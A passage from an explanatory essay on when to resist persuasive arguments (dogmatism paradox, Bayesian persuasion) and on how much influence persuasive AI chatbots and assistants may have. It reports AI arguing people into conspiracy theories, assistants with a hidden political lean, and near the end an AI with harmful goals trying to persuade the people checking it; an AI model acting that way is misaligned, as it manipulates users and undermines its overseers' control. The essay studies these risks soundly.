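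So the principle has exceptions. It is harder to say whether they include only absurd conclusions like Zeno's, or also conclusions on questions that people seriously disagree about, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

### The dogmatism paradox

Knowing that something is true seems to entitle you to ignore all future evidence against it. The philosopher Saul Kripke discovered this paradox, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it in 1973. Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, set out its premises one by one. Suppose you remember leaving your car in the school car park:

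1. You know that your car is in the car park.
2. You know that if it is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, because it supports something false.
3. If you know one thing and correctly deduce another from it, you know the second thing too.
4. So you know that any evidence that your car isn't there is misleading.
5. You should disregard evidence that you know is misleading.
6. So you should disregard any evidence that your car isn't there.

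Each premise looks harmless, but the conclusion is absurd. If your reliable friend Doug calls to say the car is gone, you should take him seriously.

A sceptic could reject the first premise and say that you never knew where your car was, since somebody might have stolen it. But similar doubts apply to almost everything, so this answer would leave people knowing very little.

Harman's answer is that getting new evidence can change what you know. Before Doug calls, you know where your car is, so you know that any evidence to the contrary is misleading. Once you have heard him, you may no longer know that the car is there. In that case, you also no longer know that his report is misleading, and you have no right to disregard it.

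As Sharon and Spectre point out, this still leaves some evidence you can disregard, because weak evidence doesn't destroy knowledge. Suppose you are 99% sure that the car is there. A report that is twice as likely when the car is gone as when it is there would lower your confidence to 98%, and you might well still know where the car is. A report that is 50 times as likely when the car is gone would instead lower your confidence to 66%, which is too low for knowledge.

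But it is risky to throw away even weak evidence. Ten independent reports of the weaker kind should together lower your confidence from 99% to about 9%. If you dismissed each one as too weak to matter by itself, you would still be at 99%. A safer rule is that you can go on believing what you know after hearing weak evidence against it, but you should keep count of that evidence.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen developed Harman's answer with the idea of "junk knowledge". Before Doug rings, you know that if he says the car isn't there, he is wrong. But you can't use this knowledge, because if he does say it, you should stop believing that he would be wrong, rather than conclude that he is wrong.

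Sharon and Spectre think these answers don't go far enough. Harman explains what to do once the evidence arrives, but he still allows you to know in advance that all the evidence you haven't seen is misleading. They object that this "amounts to claiming that knowledge isn't vulnerable until it is". Sorensen's answer works for Doug because you can't get his report without learning of it. But contrary evidence can exist without your knowing. Suppose you read in *The Times*, which is correct, that Manchester United won. *The Guardian*, an equally reliable paper that you haven't opened, has printed a different result. It seems odd that you could work out from *The Times* alone that *The Guardian* must be wrong if it disagrees.

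They trace the problem to the third premise, which philosophers call epistemic closure. Giving up closure would be hard, because we constantly gain knowledge by deducing it from what we already know. But they do not dispute Harman's account of what happens after the evidence arrives, which is what matters to someone in a conversation. She can't dismiss an argument just because she knew its conclusion was false before she heard it, and has to ask whether she still knows that.

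### Knowing that an argument must be wrong

Jeremy Fantl thinks that the answer is often yes. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarises a book he published in 2018, in which he accepts the paradox's conclusion for some beliefs. His argument has three steps:

1. You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even after spending time with an argument against it in which you can find no flaw.
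2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change your mind.

It follows that someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy should be closed-minded towards arguments that he acted under orders. Fantl means that she should be unwilling to lower her confidence even if every step of such an argument seems compelling and she can't find the mistake. She may still discuss the argument with someone she hopes to persuade, or study it, as a philosopher might spend her whole career on Zeno's paradoxes without worrying that he was right.

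The first step is the most controversial. Harman could reply that a good enough argument destroys the knowledge, so nothing is left to justify ignoring the argument. Fantl agrees this can happen, but denies that it always does. Ordinary people have very strong support for many beliefs outside their expertise, such as that the earth goes round the sun. If a clever eccentric spent an hour arguing that the sun goes round the earth, most people couldn't answer all his points, but it would be strange to say they no longer knew he was wrong.

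Fantl also argues that an amateur should be less troubled than an expert by an argument in which neither can find a flaw. This makes sense if experts are better at finding flaws. Suppose an expert would spot the flaw in 90% of bad arguments and an amateur in only 20%, and that each would wrongly reject 10% of good ones. A good argument then survives the expert's inspection 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, a likelihood ratio of 9. For the amateur, the figures are 90% and 80%, a ratio of about 1.1. If both initially thought the conclusion 20% likely, finding no flaw should raise the expert's estimate to 69% and the amateur's to only 22%.

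Ballantyne's *Let Me Think About It More* (2024) questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge. According to Fantl, one of Ballantyne's worries is that an amateur could reason that an expert who found no flaw in an argument would become less confident, so she should too. Fantl replies that she could just as well reason that an expert would probably find the flaw. The calculation supports Fantl as long as the amateur doesn't know what experts make of the argument. If she learns that they have looked for a flaw and found none, she should lower her confidence nearly as much as they do.

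Fantl's case is weaker on whether the amateur's initial view was right, because the calculation shows only that she shouldn't move far from it. Ballantyne also worries that what seems obvious to amateurs is unreliable, since they have seen too little of the relevant evidence. Fantl answers that people don't need training in ethics to know that some acts are horribly wrong. This is a good answer for beliefs about cruelty, but a weaker one for beliefs about tax policy or the safety of a drug.

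One objection is that people who are wrong also think they know. Fantl accepts this but denies that it makes his principle false. It is safe to serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, and this remains true even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients could kill someone by relying on it. Fantl says his book is not a complete guide because it barely covers how to tell whether you know something.

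This reply saves the principle but limits its use. Someone who knows that vaccines are safe and someone who is merely certain that they are dangerous can both appeal to it, and neither will feel any difference. The principle is more useful against a persuader who says "you can't answer me, so you have to give way." He also needs to show that his listener didn't have good enough grounds for her belief in the first place.

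### When every book is convincing

You can also have good reason not to change your mind without claiming to know the answer. Scott Alexander's 2013 blog essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* begins with a friend's complaint that few people have the basic skill of believing a valid argument. Alexander at first agreed, then decided it would be a terrible idea for most people to have this skill.

He had learned this from reading about ancient history when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that historians had the chronology of the ancient world badly wrong, seemed to him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals won him back, and he changed his mind several more times. He finally stopped after reading other eccentric authors. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change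 in the earth's orbit, and another to waves from a meteor strike. Each seemed to have proved his case, but they couldn't all be right.

Alexander concluded that in this field his sense of being convinced was worthless. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If somebody now shows him a brilliant argument for a different account of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but not change his mind at all. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness", after the psychological term for giving up when nothing you do seems to help.

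Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most questions, and distrusts it only when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks less educated people are right to be more cautious, because otherwise almost any smooth talker could persuade them of anything. He suggests taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time. This is a guess, and the experiments on argument quality suggest it is too pessimistic about people who care about an issue and have the facts in front of them.

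### What being convinced is worth

Alexander remarks that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, an argument's being convincing is no evidence either way. This follows from Bayes' rule. Treat the fact that an argument has convinced you as a piece of evidence. "Convinced" here means only that the argument seems right to you and you can't fault it. What you should then believe is a separate question. As with the drug studies discussed earlier, you multiply your odds by the likelihood ratio, which in this case is:

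chance of convincing you if the claim is true ÷ chance of convincing you if it is false

Suppose you think a claim is 20% likely, so the odds are 1 to 4. You then talk to a persuader who has a 48% chance of convincing you whether or not the claim is true. If he convinces you, the likelihood ratio is 1, so you should still think the claim is 20% likely. If he had only a 24% chance of convincing you when the claim was false, the ratio would be 2. The odds would become 2 to 4, and you should move to 33%.

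These numbers are only illustrative. The 48% matches the share of opponents whom the AI persuaded in the contests with expert humans, but there is no separate figure from those contests for false claims. The next table adds two more invented persuaders. In each case you begin at 20%.

| Chance of convincing you if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if he convinces you | Belief if he doesn't |
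|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 20% | 20% |
| 48% | 24% | 33% | 15% |
| 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |

The man in the third row can convince you of almost anything, so you learn very little when he succeeds. You learn more when he fails, because he usually fails only when he has nothing to support his claim. The man in the last row speaks poorly and hardly ever convinces anyone, but when he does, he is probably right. The weight you give a persuader should therefore depend on how much more often he convinces people of true things than of false ones, not on how skilled he is.

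Someone who stays at 20% in the first case has taken full account of the evidence, which happened to be worth nothing, so she isn't ignoring it. She may find it hard to stay at 20% because the argument still seems right to her.

The calculation covers only the experience of being convinced. Anything in the argument that you can check for yourself counts separately. Suppose a campaigner says that a local bridge is unsafe and mentions an inspection report. You get the report from the council, and it records cracks in two supports. If you think such a finding is four times as likely for an unsafe bridge as for a safe one, your probability that the bridge is unsafe should rise from 20% to 50%, however persuasive the campaigner was. You should still allow for how he chose the evidence. If he searched hundreds of pages for the worst finding, the ratio should be lower, because most long reports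 contain something alarming.

Some arguments can be checked completely, and being convinced by one of these is strong evidence that it is right. For example, once somebody explains the answer to Wason's selection task, a card puzzle, you can go through the explanation yourself, and you would usually notice if it were wrong. Being convinced is weakest as evidence when you have to take the premises on trust.

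People seldom know their own ratio. Alexander could estimate his because he had read several incompatible theories. If five of them had convinced him, at least four of those must have been false. Someone who has read only one such book doesn't get that warning. A listener can learn something from how other people have fared with the same kind of persuader. The finding that an AI could argue people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them suggests that the ratio can be close to 1.

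### Making falsehoods feel clear

A persuader can deliberately make false claims more convincing by making them seem clear. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when they have thought enough. They keep thinking about what confuses them and move on from what seems clear. This is usually sensible, because nobody has time to investigate everything. But a persuader who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop thinking before they find the flaws.

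Someone trying to fake the feeling of understanding convincingly would imitate the real experience. When people understand something, scattered facts suddenly fit together, which is very enjoyable. They can then sort new cases easily, explain them quickly and pass the explanation on. A conspiracy theory can offer all of this. Once you accept that a secret group controls the newspapers and universities, you can explain almost any event within seconds. One flat-earth campaigner told CNN that the universe now felt "more manageable".

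An honest teacher has to make the explanation fit the facts, which are often untidy, while a manipulator can choose whatever explanation feels clearest. His system also doesn't have to withstand a thorough investigation if people are satisfied before they begin one. In the earlier calculation, this raises the chance that he will convince you of something false.

The trick works best where mistakes are hard to notice. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when their bridges fall down, but people with a bad theory of morality or of how society works may never get such a clear sign.

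Nguyen also describes how a persuader can make people feel that they have answered an argument. Suppose a radio host tells his listeners that the mainstream media will accuse him of lying. When they do, the listeners have an explanation ready, and they may trust him more because his prediction came true. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this "evidential pre-emption". Giving way only to arguments you can't answer may therefore not protect you, because someone may have supplied you with bad answers in advance.

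Nguyen recommends suspicion of ideas that are too satisfying, much as people have learned to be wary of snacks that are a little too delicious. When an idea explains everything with no effort, he advises investigating further. He isn't saying that clear ideas are usually false, and rejecting them for being clear would be unfair to good teachers. He presents the theory as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, though it fits the evidence that people tend to believe statements that are easy to process.

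Nguyen (2023) argues in *Hostile Epistemology* that any new rule of thumb can be exploited too. For example, if people started to distrust tidy explanations, a manipulator could add a few doubts and loose ends to his.

### Persuading a perfect reasoner

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can use a listener for his own ends even if she reasons perfectly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks a defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty.

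The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which witnesses to question. The law requires him to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation. If he doesn't investigate, she acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty.

He does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. These are the results for 100 defendants:

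| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Evidence points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the judge works out that the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. (The model assumes that she convicts when the two verdicts seem equally good, but the prosecutor could make sure of it by letting slightly fewer innocent people look guilty.) She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

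She hasn't made a mistake in her reasoning. Exactly half of the people she convicts are guilty, as she believed. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, explains that such a listener's beliefs stay well calibrated, meaning that things she thinks are 50% likely are true half the time. Her average belief can't rise either. She thinks 60 defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and is certain the other 40 are innocent, which averages to the 30% she started with.

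But the investigation hasn't made her verdicts any more accurate. Without it, she would have acquitted everyone and been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is still right about 70 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 40 of the innocent ones. All the benefit has gone to the prosecutor, who gets twice as many convictions as he would have got from a perfect investigation. Perfect reasoning keeps her from misreading the evidence she gets, but she doesn't control which evidence she gets.

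A higher standard of proof would help. Suppose the judge announces that she will convict only if guilt is at least 90% likely, and the prosecutor believes her. The investigation that wins him the most convictions would then make only about three innocent people among the 100 defendants look guilty, so she would convict about 33 people and get about 97 of the 100 verdicts right. Her refusal to convict on weak evidence forces him to produce better evidence. This works only if he can. If he could run only the weaker investigation, she would acquit everybody.

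Ordinary listeners are worse off than the judge because most persuaders have no duty to report what they find. Kamenica defends the assumption of honesty for American courts by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused. Listeners also rarely know how a persuader chose his evidence. Suppose the judge wrongly thought that the investigation made only one innocent person in ten look guilty. Even if she calculated correctly from that belief, she would be 81% sure of the guilt of defendants who were only 50% likely to be guilty.

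### The costs of refusing to move

The advice to stick with your existing belief is only as good as that belief. If you got your 20% from a careful reading of the evidence, keeping it makes sense. But if you got it from an earlier persuader who was no more reliable than the present one, keeping it means siding with whoever reached you first. Alexander points out that his policy also protects beliefs that most educated people would reject. Someone who grew up among believers in astrology will find it "weird" to hear that astrology doesn't work, and if she follows a rule against weird ideas, she will dismiss the claim.

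Deferring to experts is a partial remedy. It got Alexander out of his confusion about ancient history, and it doesn't depend on which book he read first. But someone who can't judge the arguments still has to decide who the experts are. In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen raises the same difficulty about choosing a group to trust. A persuader can exploit this difficulty by attacking the real experts or inventing fake ones.

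Experts can also share a mistake. Alexander concedes that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to fall for quack medicine or violent extremism, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. If everyone followed his policy, nobody would check for such mistakes. A society may therefore do best if most people defer on most subjects while a few take strange arguments seriously, but a person still wouldn't know which group to join.

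People can also apply the policy selectively, dismissing an argument on the grounds that clever people can argue for anything, but only when they dislike its conclusion. Suppose someone who is 50% sure of a claim hears ten equally persuasive arguments, five on each side. However strong they are, they should cancel out and leave her at 50%. But if she likes the claim, and doubles her odds for each argument in its favor while dismissing the other five as rhetoric, she will reach 97%. Her reason for dismissing those five applies equally to the ones she accepted. A fair test is whether she would also have dismissed an equally persuasive argument from the same speaker for her own side.

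The policy does the most harm when the speaker is honest and knows more than the listener. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 20% chance that she needs an operation. Her surgeon would convince her 80% of the time if she needed it and 10% of the time if she didn't. If he convinces her, she should think it 67% likely that she needs it. If she tells herself that surgeons can make anything sound convincing and stays at 20%, she may turn down an operation that she probably needs. The right response depends on the speaker's ratio, and the surgeon's is very different from Velikovsky's, so she can't avoid this mistake by being more sceptical in general.

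Refusing to be moved by someone's arguments, even when you are right to refuse, may also make it harder for them to listen to yours. Fantl discusses arguing with a friend who has come to believe in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of Satan-worshipping paedophiles, and who wants you to go through the evidence point by point. If you admit that nothing could change your mind, he may reasonably lose interest, because people don't want to argue with someone who isn't willing to learn from them. If you pretend to be open to persuasion, you are deceiving him. Fantl thinks that some people have enough charm and sympathy to avoid both problems, but that it is difficult, especially online.

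## How much influence will persuasive machines have outside experiments?

Persuasive AI will probably have modest influence as a campaign tool for now, because few people choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot and most of the effect wears off. It could have much more influence through assistants people already consult every day. Experiments haven't found a limit to how persuasive AI can become, but they give little support to the idea that it could persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

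### Reach and lasting effect

A rough estimate of how far a persuader moves a whole population needs two numbers:

population shift = share of people reached × average effect on them

The effect should be whatever remains when it matters. The table shows how far average opinion would move with the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, 12.9 percentage points straight after a conversation and 1.9 after five to ten months:

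| Share of people reached | Shift straight afterwards (pp) | Shift after five to ten months (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 6.45 | 0.95 |

If a one-point shift in ratings produced a one-point shift in the vote, which is a generous assumption, a shift of 0.019 points would move 1,900 votes among ten million voters. A shift of 0.95 points would be barely enough to reverse a result of 50.9% to 49.1%.

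The last column is the relevant one for a government trying to build lasting support for a policy. Fading offers little protection against a campaign that reaches people the day before an election, because its effect would be closer to the middle column. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand says that about half the effect remained after a month in the British experiments.

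These figures also assume that nobody argues for the other side. If one side's chatbot reached half the population and a rival's equally persuasive chatbot reached 40%, subtracting one effect from the other would leave a lasting shift of only 0.19 points. Stafford expects something like this. People who have just heard one side, especially during an election, will usually hear the other, and whatever led them to their original view is still there after the conversation.

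Research on ordinary campaigns gives similar reasons for doubt. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political adverts and found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or audience. Neither study tested a chatbot that can answer objections. But in the preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan and three co-authors expect AI to face the same obstacles. They think most people will keep following little political news, and that AI will reinforce their habits more than it changes them.

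### Getting people to talk to the chatbot

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says getting someone's attention is harder. Researchers avoid this difficulty by paying people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure the difficulty by running ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot.

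One of the adverts offered people $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. This suggests that a campaign would struggle to get people to talk to a chatbot, even if it paid them. But people ignore most online adverts, so the share who would ever discuss politics with an AI could be higher.

Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advert to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or one vote for every 2,300 people who saw it. The estimate assumes that each conversation has a lasting effect of five percentage points. They took this figure from their survey experiment, in which a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Winning someone's support for that policy is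 probably easier than winning their vote.

They also compared the costs of different methods:

| Method | Cost per vote |
|---|---|
| YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip | $100 |
| Chatbot, with an advert on Meta | $74 |
| Chatbot, with an advert on Meta and a $1 payment | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from the survey website Prolific | $48 |

The chatbots' apparent price advantage depends on how the researchers adjusted the results for real life. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the adverts and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. Using 14% would have cut the adverts' cost per vote from $100 to about $7. The chatbot's effect would probably shrink too, since the people who came from Meta engaged with it less than survey participants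 did. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

In these experiments, the chatbots were no more persuasive than a three-minute video of a teacher or real campaign adverts. Newer systems might do better. The chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation and had instructions to listen and build rapport, whereas the AI that beat expert debaters wrote about 1,900 words and focused on information. To use that approach, a campaign would have to find people willing to read that much.

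### What campaigns are already doing

Campaigns have been experimenting with conversational AI for several years. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, was the first to use conversational AI in automated phone calls, in 2023. Jason Palmer, a little-known challenger to Joe Biden, used AI avatars heavily and won the Democratic primary in American Samoa. Publicity about the AI may have helped these candidates as much as its messages did.

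Political campaigns have since put AI to more serious use in text messages. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reported for NPR that companies are training bots to sound like candidates and hold thousands of personalised conversations at once. The bots also record what each voter wants, which campaigns use to plan later messages. The head of one such company, Akillion, told NPR that many of his clients were running for office.

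The best-documented case involves Convos, a company that sends mass texts for campaigns and uses a chatbot to answer replies. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a Democratic-aligned group hired Convos to message more than a million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. Voters could text back questions about the campaign at any time.

A million messages could still lead to few conversations. If only 0.9% of those voters had replied more than once, as with the Meta advert, there would have been about 9,000 conversations. At a lasting effect of five percentage points, those conversations would have gained about 450 votes. A text from a campaign may get more replies than an advert, so the true numbers could be several times higher.

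Ordinary text messages, sent without any chatbot, can also raise turnout slightly. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which text messages raised turnout in the 2018 American midterms by 0.25 percentage points. At that rate, texting a million people would bring out 2,500 extra voters, though some might vote for the other side.

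Hackenburg and colleagues say that covert influence operations reportedly also use AI for two-way conversations, citing the AI company Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. This shows that people are trying to use AI this way, but not how many minds they have changed. To find out, researchers would have to let a campaign's chatbot contact randomly chosen voters and compare them with voters it did not contact.

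Elections so far give some grounds for calm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that the worst predictions about generative AI in recent national elections didn't come true, partly because of how people get information and decide whom to trust. But campaigns in those elections had less persuasive models than today's, and few used chatbots on a large scale. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that the greater danger is AI gradually reducing people's trust in institutions, which could happen without changing any election result.

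### The assistants people already use

Campaigns have to pay for attention, but general-purpose assistants already have it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. People start these conversations themselves, often because they want help with something, so the difficulty Simon describes hardly arises.

An assistant can also influence people without being instructed to. A model might, for example, describe one party's policies more warmly because of patterns in its training text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies of this kind of influence, Potter and colleagues (2024) and Yousefi and Madsen (2026), as evidence that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views.

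A chatbot could also promote a politician in a conversation about something else. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jacob Teeny, who studies persuasion at Northwestern University, gives the example of someone who asks about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Someone asking for a recipe has no reason to prepare objections to a politician.

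A slight lean in widely used AI assistants could influence voters more than a determined campaign. If half of all voters used assistants that leaned the same way, and this moved them by a lasting 0.5 points on average, the average across all voters would shift by 0.25 points. That is about 13 times the shift from a campaign that reached 1% of voters and moved them by a lasting 1.9 points. Rival campaigns also partly cancel each other out, whereas assistants that share a lean would not.

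Repeated conversations might also sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose someone talks to an assistant about the same issue once a month, each conversation moves her by 10 points, and half of the accumulated change fades before the next. She would be 10 points from her starting view after the first conversation, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and would eventually approach 20. But if she had already heard all the assistant's arguments, later conversations might only restore what had faded, and she would never get past 10. Nobody has yet tested which is closer to the truth over many months. The four-week study by Carrillo and colleagues gives some reason to expect that people with strong convictions would resist.

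Whether this influence is harmful depends partly on what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so someone who asks an assistant about a policy instead of watching partisan videos may end up better informed. They cite a study in which conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as internet searches did. But an assistant that is more accurate than people's other sources could still nudge them towards one side.

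### Who decides what the AI argues for

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. First, access could be unequal, since large companies, well-funded campaigns and governments could afford the best systems and use them in place of human persuaders. Second, the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for, and they would keep that power even if everyone had the same access.

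GPT-5.2's tendency to argue against conspiracy theories it was told to promote is a benign example, because the theories were mostly false. But if a popular model would argue for a tax cut and refused to argue against it, supporters of the tax cut would gain an advantage that their opponents couldn't buy from that company.

Owners may also want their models to express their views. The Spokesman-Review reports that companies have tried to make the most popular chatbots appear politically neutral, while other chatbots are openly meant to reflect their owners' opinions. Its example of the second kind is Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X.

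Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that society has to choose who gets to use persuasive AI. He argues in *Import AI 462* that if society leaves the choice to the market, advertising and marketing will become far more effective, perhaps at other people's expense. If only governments have persuasive AI, authoritarian ones could use it to stay in power.

Some developments work against the concentration of persuasive power. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich opponent. Small open-source models can also be made persuasive, so the leading companies don't have complete control over who can use persuasive AI. But scammers can download these models too, and a large organisation can still pay to put its chatbot in front of more people. If reach matters more than persuasiveness, the companies with the most users have the greatest advantage.

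### Could AI persuade almost anyone of almost anything?

Some predictions go well beyond present results. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *Weaponising AI*, from King's College London, claims that AI will soon have unprecedented influence over what people believe, because it can produce huge numbers of statements that sound factual.

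An AI could be more persuasive than any human and still fail to persuade most people of most things. Stafford and Simon both describe the fear that it could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and both reject it. For that to be possible, several things would have to be true:

1. For almost any person and any claim, there is some series of messages that would make her believe it.
2. The AI can work out what to write from what it knows about her.
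3. She keeps reading for long enough.
4. Her new belief survives what she later sees and hears.

There is some historical support for the first condition. People brought up in different societies have sincerely held incompatible beliefs about gods, medicine and the shape of the earth, so people can come to believe a wide range of things. But they learned those beliefs over many years, from families and neighbours who shared them, and a stranger's messages may not have the same effect. Some false claims are also so easy to check that no argument will make people believe them, such as the claim that it is raining on them when they are standing in bright sunshine.

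The second condition looks doubtful because giving the AI information about the listener made it hardly any more persuasive in the *Science* study. That information was fairly basic, though, and an assistant that has talked to someone for years would have far more.

Reading time limits the method that has worked best so far, which is to make many claims. If the extra claims explain why full-speed AI (about 37 claims per conversation) beat slowed AI (about 12) by 4.2 points, each doubling of claims added about 2.6 points. Gaining another 13 points would then take five more doublings, or nearly 1,200 claims. At the same number of words per claim, that is about 60,000 words, which would take four hours to read at 250 words a minute. This extrapolates far beyond the conversations studied, but it suggests that AI would need a different method, or much better claims, to become vastly more persuasive.

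The fourth condition also looks doubtful, at least after a single conversation, because the AI's effect faded even though the researchers did nothing to reverse it.

This evidence doesn't establish a limit on how persuasive AI could become. The most persuasive combination in the *Science* study moved people who disagreed by an average of 26.1 points, and newer models or better training could move them further. In December 2025, Rand told AFP that the maximum extent to which AI can change people's minds still needed further research. The later contests with expert humans weren't designed to measure it.

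The experiments also provide little evidence about whether AI can persuade people of almost anything. The contests used policies that debaters expected to defend well, and even then the AI failed to win over about half of the opponents. The people AI talked into conspiracy theories had been undecided at the start. A better test would have an AI argue for claims that people reject firmly and with good reason, then check what they believe months later.

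Multiplying reach by average effect can also understate the danger, because some people's decisions matter far more than others'. A scammer needs only a few victims. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with harmful goals could try to persuade the people responsible for checking it. Convincing three people on a safety team could be dangerous without changing average public opinion.
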